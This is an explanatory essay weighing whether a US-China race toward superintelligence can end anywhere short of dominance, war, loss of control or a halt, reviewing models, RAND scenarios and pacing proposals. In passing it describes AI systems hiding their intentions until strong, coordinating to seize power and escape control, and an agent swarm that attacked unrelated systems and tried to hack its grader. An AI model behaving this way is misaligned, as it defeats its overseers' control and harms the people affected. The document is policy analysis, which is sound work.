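# Whether an AI race toward superintelligence makes intermediate governance outcomes unlikely

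## What the claim says and what would count as a middle outcome

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but companies including Meta and Alibaba now explicitly aim to, according to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.). The US government has come to see the race as a national one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that in 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI, and that President Trump has since said that whoever wins AI wins.

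Some writers on AI policy think a race toward superintelligence can end only with one side dominating the rest, a war between great powers, humans losing control of the technology, or everyone agreeing to stop. Others expect partial limits, rough parity or ordinary regulation to keep the world between these extremes, perhaps for a long time. Most of this disagreement is about facts, but part of it comes from loose wording, because "there is no middle ground" can mean at least three different things.

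### The basic terms

Definitions of superintelligence vary somewhat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, confine it to economically relevant domains and concede that the field has no agreed definition. Some experts surveyed by Amadori and colleagues use a more demanding definition, AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues add that expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

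A race is a competition in which each developer or state moves faster than it would choose to if its rivals slowed down too. For example, a company is racing if it would gladly spend another year on safety testing but fears what a competitor would do in that time. A company that hurries only because it likes its product is not racing in this sense. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

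This race differs from an ordinary commercial one because it may lead to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces more capable AI. Human researchers would then no longer be the bottleneck, and the developer with the best AI would also improve it fastest. On that reasoning, a lead of a few months would widen once research is automated. Rendall and colleagues point out that this feedback loop could also involve chips, if AI helps to design and manufacture them, and they think AI coding agents' current work in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the loop. They also cite sceptics who doubt that the loop would lead to runaway improvement, or who expect procurement, production and everyday practice to slow its effects.

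If the lead did keep widening, it might become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals together. This requires much more than being ahead, since a country can have the best AI companies in the world and still be unable to disarm a nuclear power. Amadori and colleagues list the capabilities that people who expect such an advantage have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation and missile defences good enough to undo mutual assured destruction.

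Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. It could come suddenly, through a system that cooperates until it is strong enough not to, or gradually, as governments and firms hand over one decision after another to AI.

### Extremes, and what lies between them

Four outcomes count as extreme: one actor's lasting dominance, war between major powers, loss of human control over AI, and a complete enforced halt. An outcome is extreme if it departs far from the present, whether or not it would be bad, and some proponents of the claim want the halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, compares four scenarios: a global halt, a US national project to win the race, a light-touch world much like the present one, and a standoff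 in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI. It gives the halt a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, and a medium risk of locking in a bad political order. Each of the other scenarios gets at least one "high" rating. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still treats catastrophe and human extinction as the likely default.

The claim appeals to people with opposite aims. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first builder of superintelligence to keep control of it and gain a decisive advantage, and an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents agree that the system would be that powerful but expect its builder to lose control. The first group tends to conclude that its own side must win the race, and the second that everyone must stop racing. Both can strengthen their case by ruling out a middle outcome, which is a reason to check the argument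 carefully but not to dismiss it.

An intermediate outcome is any lasting arrangement between the extremes in which several powers keep developing AI under some restraint. The restraint can come from at least four sources.

A middle outcome can come from a partial agreement, which limits some AI activities or their speed but lets the rest of the competition continue. An example would be a deal to slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, urges this course in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

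A middle outcome can come from a balance among several AI powers, none strong enough to dictate to the others. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea hope to create such a balance by gaining an edge in chips, energy, talent or some other input. The Council doubts that they can if building the best models keeps requiring huge amounts of power and capital.

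Mutual deterrence does not require a treaty or evenly spread capability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known proposal, states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Barnett and Scher list the scheme's need for only limited cooperation as an advantage, and its ambiguous stability and high risk of war as drawbacks.

Finally, development can continue under national regulation, with each government setting rules for the companies on its territory. Amodei (2026) proposes principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) give an early and rather relaxed statement of the same expectation in *AI and Geopolitics*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. They predict that humanity "will learn to muddle through" with AI as it has with other technologies.

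### Three claims that sound like one

A person who denies that there is a middle ground may mean that middle outcomes cannot be the final state, that they cannot last long enough to matter, or that rivals cannot reach partial agreements at all. These are separate claims, and evidence that refutes one need not refute the others.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power used in any single AI training run, and kept the agreement for fifteen years. This would show that rivals can reach partial agreements, and most people would grant that this one had lasted long enough to matter. We still wouldn't know whether it would last forty years. Suppose instead that the two countries never signed anything, but fear of sabotage kept both developing AI slowly for the same fifteen years. A middle outcome would have lasted, but the claim that rivals cannot agree would not be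 refuted. A treaty that its parties signed and then broke within months would refute only that claim.

The distinction matters because writers who sound equally pessimistic hold different versions of the claim. The online essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists three stable end states: one nation in control, several nations none of which ever gains a decisive advantage, and existential catastrophe. It treats both MAIM and a global moratorium as states that the world might reach and sustain for a while, but without delaying superintelligence by "more than a few decades". This rules out either as a final outcome but leaves open that they could matter, since a few decades is longer than deep learning has dominated AI.

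The essay also assigns probabilities to the end states, and they make a middle outcome more likely than its framing suggests. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries for sole control, with a one in four chance of avoiding catastrophe if it does, and a one-third chance that it tries for a shared outcome, with a three in four chance of avoiding catastrophe. Together these imply about a 58% chance of catastrophe, 25% of an enduring balance among several nations, and 17% of control by one. The shared outcomes include a single international ASI project under inspection and a MAIM standoff that holds until the parties sign an enforceable treaty. These probabilities are one writer's guesses, with no data behind them.

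How long an arrangement needs to last depends on what the time is for. Amodei wants capabilities to grow slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. Barnett and Scher think that learning to build superintelligence safely could take decades of dedicated research. A ten-year agreement might be long enough for Amodei's purpose but too short for theirs. Their own halt would also be temporary, ending once the field could justify confidence in going on, and they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. If being temporary disqualifies an arrangement, it disqualifies the halt too. The claim about finality is therefore the easiest of the three to defend but the least useful for deciding what to do.

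### What the claim assumes

All three versions are conditional. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts dominance, loss of control or great-power war for a world without international coordination on preventing dangerous AI development. A comprehensive treaty would remove that premise, so it would not show the model to be wrong. A partial agreement is the harder case, because some of the competition continues and could destroy the limits the parties agreed on. If every successful agreement counts as the end of the race, the claim becomes true by definition.

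Some models instead rule out middle outcomes by limiting the options available to states. Roussel and colleagues let each of two states choose only between racing and pausing. A state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that pauses runs none from its own programme. They chose two options because, they argue, governments actually decide this way. The model is useful for studying when a pause would serve a state's own interest, but it cannot show that a half-measure would fail, because neither state can try one.

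The other, technical condition is that AI progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* allows that the future would then be much harder to predict. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes such a future in its scenario "A Bright Winter", where developers run out of high-quality data and the frontier shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. In 2026 such a plateau looks like a weak basis for hope, because the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* report that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

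### RAND's eight scenarios

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) contains the widest published set of outcomes of this kind. The team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. They arranged the scenarios by whether a single actor leads the development of AGI or several run close together, and by whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. The last column of the table below, which is not from RAND, sorts the scenarios by the definitions above.

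| Scenario | What happens | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI; the US and its allies restrict chips and pull ahead | Intermediate, with an unequal balance |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China reach rough parity and compete everywhere | Intermediate, with a high risk of war |
| The Wild Frontier | Cheap AGI spreads to states, firms and criminals; governments weaken | Neither |
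| The Corked Bottle | An accident leads to a treaty with monitoring, which both powers skirt | Intermediate, a leaky partial agreement |
| The New '90s | The US government takes control of AGI; rivals trail by more than a year | Dominance |
| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits centralised regimes; China's influence spreads as America's shrinks | Dominance |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems coordinate, seek power and escape human control | Loss of control |
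| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China, fearing permanent decline, takes radical action against the US lead | War |

Two of the scenarios fit their labels badly. Pavel and colleagues file The Corked Bottle under halted development, but in their description both powers keep funding powerful AGI, only more slowly. That is a partial agreement with poor verification. The Wild Frontier avoids every extreme, since it has no dominant power, no war between major powers and no halt. But it also has hardly any restraint, and few people would choose it.

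In the table, every scenario with several developers avoids the extremes, and every scenario with one leader ends in one of them. This pattern is not a finding, because Pavel and colleagues wrote the one-leader scenarios to assume, for the most part, clear dominance by a single actor. They say they were looking for extreme outcomes and did not try to map all possible futures. One of the drafts they showed to interviewees, The New Renaissance, had AGI development continuing under strict controls, but none of the final eight scenarios is built around that idea. The scenarios show that informed people can describe middle outcomes in detail, but not how probable those outcomes are.

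### Where the disagreement lies

Whether a mutual pause is stable depends heavily on how much the winner of the race would gain. Roussel and colleagues represent this as a number between 0, where winning brings no special advantage, and 1, where the winner takes everything. The lower the number, the less states need to fear catastrophe for a pause to be stable. Nobody knows the actual value. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a rival's missile submarines and so cancel its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Pavel and colleagues add that a fast follower might get most of the benefit without leading.

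How states respond to falling behind also matters. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the fear of permanent inferiority drives a state towards war. In Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario, much the same fear keeps everyone's AI development slow. The result depends on what the weaker side can see of its rival's progress and whether it can interfere without attacking.

The racers' motives are just as uncertain. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If each side hurries mainly because it believes the other is hurrying, both may prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race and lack only the confidence to pause first. Roussel and colleagues call this situation the world of Trust. Reassurance could help a good deal there, but it would do very little to change the behavior of a government that wanted dominance for its own sake.

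The last point in dispute is whether partial limits would hold once agreed. In The Corked Bottle both powers cheat, partly because verification, or checking that parties comply, is patchy. A limit holds only if other parties can discover a violation and respond before the violator has gained enough to ignore them, and recursive self-improvement would shorten the time they have.

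## The case that a race leaves only extreme outcomes

Most arguments that a race can end only at an extreme depend on recursive self-improvement. Their wording varies, but the strongest version has five premises:

1. AI takes over the main bottlenecks of AI research from people.
2. From then on the developer with the best AI improves fastest, so its lead grows.
3. A large enough lead is decisive, even against nuclear-armed rivals.
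4. Rivals can see this coming, and nothing short of war would let them prevent it.
5. No agreement or outside force stops the race.

If all five are true, the race ends in dominance, war or loss of control. The first three imply that somebody will eventually build a system able to defeat every army in the world. The builder dominates if they can control the system, and if they can't, nobody else is strong enough to take control back. The race ends in war if a rival attacks before either happens.

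The fourth premise therefore affects only which extreme outcome the race ends in. If rivals noticed nothing, or noticed and hesitated, the race would still end in dominance or loss of control. A critic who shows that governments would be reluctant to attack has shown that one extreme is less likely, but hasn't shown that a middle outcome is possible. But the premise also includes the claim that rivals have no option between war and submission, and if that is false, the conclusion no longer follows.

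Supporters of the dominance doctrine accept much of the same argument. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Rendall and colleagues recount that he hoped the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to make its systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

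### Whether the laggard attacks

*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) sets out the argument most fully. It starts from the claim that rapid AI progress should make world politics easier to forecast than usual, because access to AI capabilities would determine almost everything else. Once AI has automated research, the deciding factor becomes how good each actor's strongest AI is at improving AI. Superpowers that understand this would race with heavy state support, either through a national project or companies that the state funds and protects from foreign spies.

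What happens next depends on what the laggard knows. If AI research follows a highly predictable course, or if rivals can see clearly into the leader's programme, the laggard will at some point realise that it will lose everything if it waits but can still stop the leader if it acts now. The paper predicts that the laggard will then launch a violent strike on the leader's research programme, causing a war between superpowers. If progress is erratic and the leader hides it well, the laggard never sees a clear last chance to act, and the leader carries on until it gains a decisive advantage or loses control of its own systems.

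The paper treats predictability and visibility as alternatives, but a lagging government probably needs some of each. Even if it can see exactly how good its rival's AI is today, it still has to guess when that AI will become decisive, and knowing how fast AI improves in general doesn't tell it how far ahead its rival is. With only one of these, it might attack on a false alarm or wait too long. The model also needs a reason why the two sides would fight then instead of bargaining. The usual one is a commitment problem, since the leader cannot credibly promise to spare a rival that it will soon be able to overpower.

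*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a scenario in which intelligence officials tell a nuclear power's leaders that a rival is within three months of having superintelligence and the means to disable all their nuclear forces. The essay predicts tensions higher than at the peak of the Cold War, with a greater risk of accidents and a plausible risk of deliberate nuclear war. It also describes a case in which the laggards find out but do too little, because the front-runner offers token concessions and they underestimate the danger. The front-runner's project then gains the few months it needs. The essay cites the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme as a precedent, since two years passed between a defector's revelations and the first foreign inspections. That precedent counts against the prediction of a strike, but it suggests that the front-runner would become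 dominant, which is also an extreme outcome.

### What is left for middle powers

Countries other than the superpowers have few good options in this model. According to *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower's programme by withholding their part of the AI supply chain, but the superpowers could probably build domestic replacements within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them. The paper considers this deterrent very shaky because the red lines would be "both hazy and terminal". Nobody could say exactly which step in AI research would cross the line, and the only punishment threatened is a nuclear strike.

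A middle power may therefore resort to allying with one superpower and hoping it wins, a strategy the paper calls the Vassal's Wager. The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war, and then respects its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met given the ones before it, the wager would succeed less than a quarter of the time.

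Allies seem to be in a better position than this today. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, describes the United Arab Emirates as "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because the country used its capital, energy and location to win access to advanced American models. But this bargaining power depends on the United States needing what the country offers, and the wager concerns a later time when the patron may need nothing from its allies.

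*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a companion paper to the model, argues that middle powers need not accept this. It proposes a coalition that would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. Countries that pursued dangerous research outside the agreement would face growing penalties, up to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, each superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and this might turn racing into cooperation.

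For the plan to work, however, the coalition must form before a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach. After that, the superpower may accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory. The prediction of three extreme endings is therefore a warning about what happens if the coalition forms too late or never.

### What winning would require

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reaches a similar list by asking how a race can stop. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, names four possible endings:

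- An agreement or an outside force stops the race.
- One party builds strong AGI first and then stops the others.
- The racers destroy each other's capacity to race.
- Several racers develop superintelligence at roughly the same speed.

On this account, being first is not enough to win, because the others will also reach superintelligence unless the first party stops them. Aguirre doubts that anyone could do so peacefully. He expects military or cyber means to lead to war, and he calls it "magical thinking" to suppose that an AI might simply persuade the other parties to give up. Rivals would also have reason to act early, because the new system would threaten everybody if it were not under control and its owner's adversaries if it were. Their first moves might be small, such as sabotaging training runs or attacking chip manufacturing, but he argues that the attacks would end only when the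 parties could no longer race or no longer attack.

The fourth ending, rough parity, matters most here because it sounds like a middle outcome. Aguirre argues against it in two steps. Racing at full speed makes it likely that every side loses control, and if they do keep control, several hostile parties hold extremely powerful capabilities, which he says "looks like war again". The second step is weak as it stands, because hostile states have been able to destroy each other since the middle of the last century and have not fought a nuclear war. AI may be different because, according to the middle-powers paper, whoever automates research first has a lead that can only grow, so there is no stable balance like the nuclear one. But this would show only that parity does not last, not that it leads to war.

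In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to supporters of racing by granting two assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating, because a state would have to get past three barriers in turn.

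War is the first barrier. A state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence means, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they had a good chance of winning. Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing. Secrecy is unlikely, because others can monitor the data centres, energy, supply chains and researchers that such a project needs. And if rivals think they can win, the race must be so close that nobody has enough of a lead to take time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because rivals who can steal the leader's work will keep pace with it, and those who cannot have more reason to attack.

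Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack with a limited cyber or conventional strike, believing it could keep the conflict from becoming an all-out war. They cite a war game about AI races in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real governments, because its players did not risk their own cities.

A state that avoids war must still keep control of the superintelligence it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if superintelligence is militarily decisive. A superintelligence could overpower all other militaries and advanced AI systems only if its capabilities leapt ahead very fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control.

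The last barrier is domestic. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over its own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. This point usefully corrects the other versions of the argument. In most of them, "one superpower dominates" is a single outcome, with little discussion of who would rule the superpower.

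Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

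That result depends heavily on how little a lone racer gains. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a government chooses to race because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. Roussel and colleagues also make how bad losing control would be the key variable in their model. They find signs that states increasingly see it as harmful, which would make a mutual pause more attractive.

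### Endings that last and endings that do not

The works above differ on which of these outcomes are final. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* does not count even a global nuclear war as final, because it would set civilisation back by decades or centuries and the survivors would probably face much the same choice again. The essay argues that a world in which relative power shifts dramatically cannot last long, and it puts about a 50% chance on reaching a stable state by the end of 2031.

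The essay counts its balance among several nations as stable if it lasts until at least the end of this century, a less demanding standard than the word "stable" suggests.

The idea that power will eventually collect in one place predates the current debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. He wrote about the subject in papers from 2004 and 2006 (listed in Pablo, 2022). His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He thought this more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and partly because better surveillance could make central control easier. He also noted that cryptography might make it harder.

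The singleton hypothesis gives little support to the claim that a race rules out middle outcomes. It sets no date beyond "eventually", so several powers could share the world for two centuries before a singleton formed. A singleton can take very different forms, including a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone helps to enforce. Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence against every violator would require at least some of a singleton's powers. The hypothesis therefore groups together outcomes that people in the current debate regard as opposites.

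The sharpest disagreements concern a halt and mutual deterrence:

| Work | A halt or moratorium | Deterrence between racers |
|---|---|---|
| *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* and its companion paper | Prevents all three endings if it comes early enough | No stable balance, because the lead keeps growing |
| Aguirre | One of the four endings; humanity could later decide to go further | Attacks continue until they become a catastrophic war |
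| Katzke and Futerman | Stable, since no state gains by breaking it while others comply | Fear of war may be enough to enforce a treaty |
| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Temporary, a few decades at most | Temporary, but could hold until a lasting treaty |

Part of the disagreement about a halt is technical. Most proposals rely on controlling advanced chips and the factories that make them. MIRI argues that a coalition that controlled both could prevent superintelligence even if some countries stayed outside the agreement. Rendall and colleagues object that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Katzke and Futerman concede that such improvements would make their treaty harder to maintain. If Rendall and colleagues are right, a halt that relies on hardware controls will weaken over time even if every government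 wants to keep it.

Some people support a limit on AI development that they do not expect to last. In July 2026, a proposal called Plan A recommended that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" so that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to a commenter in an online discussion of the proposal, *AI 2040 Plan A* expects the treaty to fall apart eventually, but supports it because research on making AI safe could get ahead in the meantime.

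The other part of the disagreement is about what a halt would stop. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. Their treaty would cover only projects aimed at superintelligence, so states could keep competing in the rest of AI. That makes it a partial agreement, although they present the choice as one between racing and cooperating. Aguirre's proposal goes further, with hard caps on computing power and a ban on AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. But he too would let companies keep developing powerful AI tools and profiting from them. Because neither proposal would halt all AI development, both allow an intermediate outcome, provided that governments act before the race has gone too far.

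### Where a middle outcome can reappear

The first three premises are empirical claims about technology and weapons. Nobody can yet test the second or third directly, because AI has not fully automated its own development. The fourth combines a factual claim about what spies can find out with a prediction about how governments behave. The fifth describes a political choice, so even if it is true today, it could be false in two years.

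Other analysts treat several of these premises as open questions. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman have set out eight possible "AI worlds", according to a summary by UDLAP, a university in Mexico. They ask whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The argument for extreme outcomes depends on a "yes" to the first two questions, and a "yes" to the third makes it much stronger.

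The premise that AI will automate AI research could be partly true. Aguirre describes feedback loops that run at different speeds. AI systems can build tools for themselves in days or weeks, but training a new model takes a year or two, and better hardware takes longer. If the slow loops limit the fast ones, progress will speed up without becoming explosive, and governments will have time to regulate or negotiate. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* warns that even if progress plateaued completely, weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power through mass unemployment, and allow large-scale manipulation, with democracies and middle powers most exposed.

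To pull away from a follower, the leading AI programme needs a shorter doubling time or a way to slow the follower down, for instance by cutting off its chips. If both programmes double their capability every six months and one started six months earlier, the leader adds more capability in every period, but the follower stays six months behind, at half the leader's level. Copying and theft help followers catch up. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, describes open models closing the gap with the frontier within months. If followers can keep this up after AI automates research, the likely result is a balance among several powers.

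A constant lead could still be decisive if enough happened in six months. Kokotajlo (2019) defended a similar view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but he later admitted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the key arguments "was importantly flawed". In *Superintelligence 7*, part of Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

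Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would be decisive only if it gave a state a sudden leap in military capability and undermined its rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the rival could still retaliate, the world would be very unequal but not under one state's control.

The two models also conflict over the need for a sudden leap. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, the laggard watches the gap widen and eventually attacks. Katzke and Futerman consider a gradual decisive lead unlikely, because rivals would see it coming long before it was complete and would interfere or steal the technology. They also expect gradual advances to spread across borders, so a state could stay competitive without being at the frontier. If they are right, a laggard is most likely to keep up in the same slow, visible race that would give it time to plan an attack.

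Theft, coercion and sabotage are possible responses to a rival's lead. If one of them reliably slowed the leader without starting a war, the result could be a tense standoff, which is what supporters of MAIM hope for. The argument that a race leaves only extreme outcomes holds only if such measures would fail or escalate. Aguirre asserts that they would escalate, but that depends on how each side judges the other's intentions and how much damage it can absorb.

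The argument also assumes, though the numbered premises don't state it, that whoever gains a decisive advantage will use it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could hold such an advantage in turn without any of them trying to make its influence permanent. Yet in one of the paper's scenarios, a government uses superintelligence to give up its power and grant everyone a roughly equal say. This is possible, but it depends entirely on the goodwill of whoever is in charge.

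Someone can think each premise is likely without thinking the whole argument is probably sound. If each of the first four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true. The other 59% would include some extreme outcomes too, because the fourth premise can fail without ruling out dominance, and humans could lose control of AI that was never militarily decisive.

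**Nobody stops the race.** This premise is unusual because governments that believe the other four have a reason to make it false. If leaders on both sides thought that racing would probably end in war or loss of control, each would want to stop as long as the other did. Aguirre calls such a contest a "suicide race" and compares it with the late Cold War, when Washington and Moscow realised that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker and agreed to reduce their arsenals. Those agreements left both countries with thousands of nuclear weapons, so the escape he describes was only a partial limit. The argument's pessimism is most justified when beliefs are mixed, for example when one government expects a decisive advantage, trusts its engineers to keep control, and doubts that its rival would hold back.

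## The case that partial limits can hold between rivals

Rivals can agree to restrain the most dangerous part of a competition and keep competing in everything else. People who expect this to work for AI think that Washington and Beijing fear some of the same disasters, and that each could give up the activities most likely to cause them without falling behind. Most do not expect the two governments to trust each other or the race to end.

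Rivals have already reached a small, partial agreement about AI. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. But the two presidents probably gave up nothing they wanted, so their agreement is poor evidence about whether rivals would accept limits that required a real sacrifice.

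### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The most discussed proposal is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where Amodei gives two reasons to slow down now. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

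Under pacing, companies would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei wants companies to admit such evaluators first, then democracies to coordinate with each other, and finally the United States and its allies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, though the steps need not come strictly in that order. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise the international agreements he has in mind, from the most feasible to the hardest:

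1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Tests of new models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
4. "Full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

The first two would barely slow the race. A state could obey both and still gain a decisive advantage, or lose control of its own systems before releasing them. They are still worth having because they would make terrorism and accidents less likely, and because governments that test models together learn something about each other's intentions. But only the third and fourth restrain the feedback loop behind the argument for extreme outcomes, and the strictest form of the fourth is nearly a halt. The case for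 a middle outcome by agreement therefore depends heavily on the speed limit.

### What a speed limit would cost

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

Amodei's second essay, which Lifland (2026) quotes at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company should not be allowed to use it to improve future models. Amodei proposes this rule for American legislation, but governments could also write it into a treaty.

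A waiting period before researchers may use a new AI model slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress at any moment is proportional to the capability of the best model researchers may use. If *r* is the growth rate without a wait, the growth rate *g* with a wait of length *L* satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*gL*). If capability would otherwise double every year, a 75-day wait increases the doubling time to about 13.6 months. If it would otherwise double every month, the same wait increases the doubling time to about 2.2 months, cutting the speed by more than half. Real research also depends on people and chips, so the effect would be smaller, but the wait would still mainly limit extremely fast progress.

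Whether a slowdown gives up any strategic advantage depends on who else slows down. Suppose American companies are a year ahead. If both countries drop to half speed, Chinese companies need two years instead of one to reach the current American level, so the Americans lose none of their lead. If only the Americans drop to half speed, their lead is gone after two years. In that time they make one year's progress, so they gain one extra year for safety work. Slowing to a quarter of full speed would use up the lead in 16 months and gain the same one year.

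According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He also thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than that, gaining the extra time he wants would require China to slow down too.

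The comparison with missiles is weakest on the question of how much is enough. A country with enough missiles to retaliate can accept a cap, because more missiles would add little to its safety. Nobody has identified an equivalent level of AI capability at which a government could stop worrying about a rival's lead. An equal limit on the speed of AI development would also preserve whatever gap existed when the parties signed, which suits the leader. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

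Cold War precedents may not reassure Beijing. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in which the columnist described how Washington and Moscow had slowly built up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks negotiating over speed is a mistake. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she accepts that the two governments will not agree soon about privacy, censorship, military uses or the values AI should serve. But she argues that "they need agreement on catastrophe". Neither gains if AI systems copy themselves freely, evade oversight, build their own successors or help someone cause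 a biological disaster.

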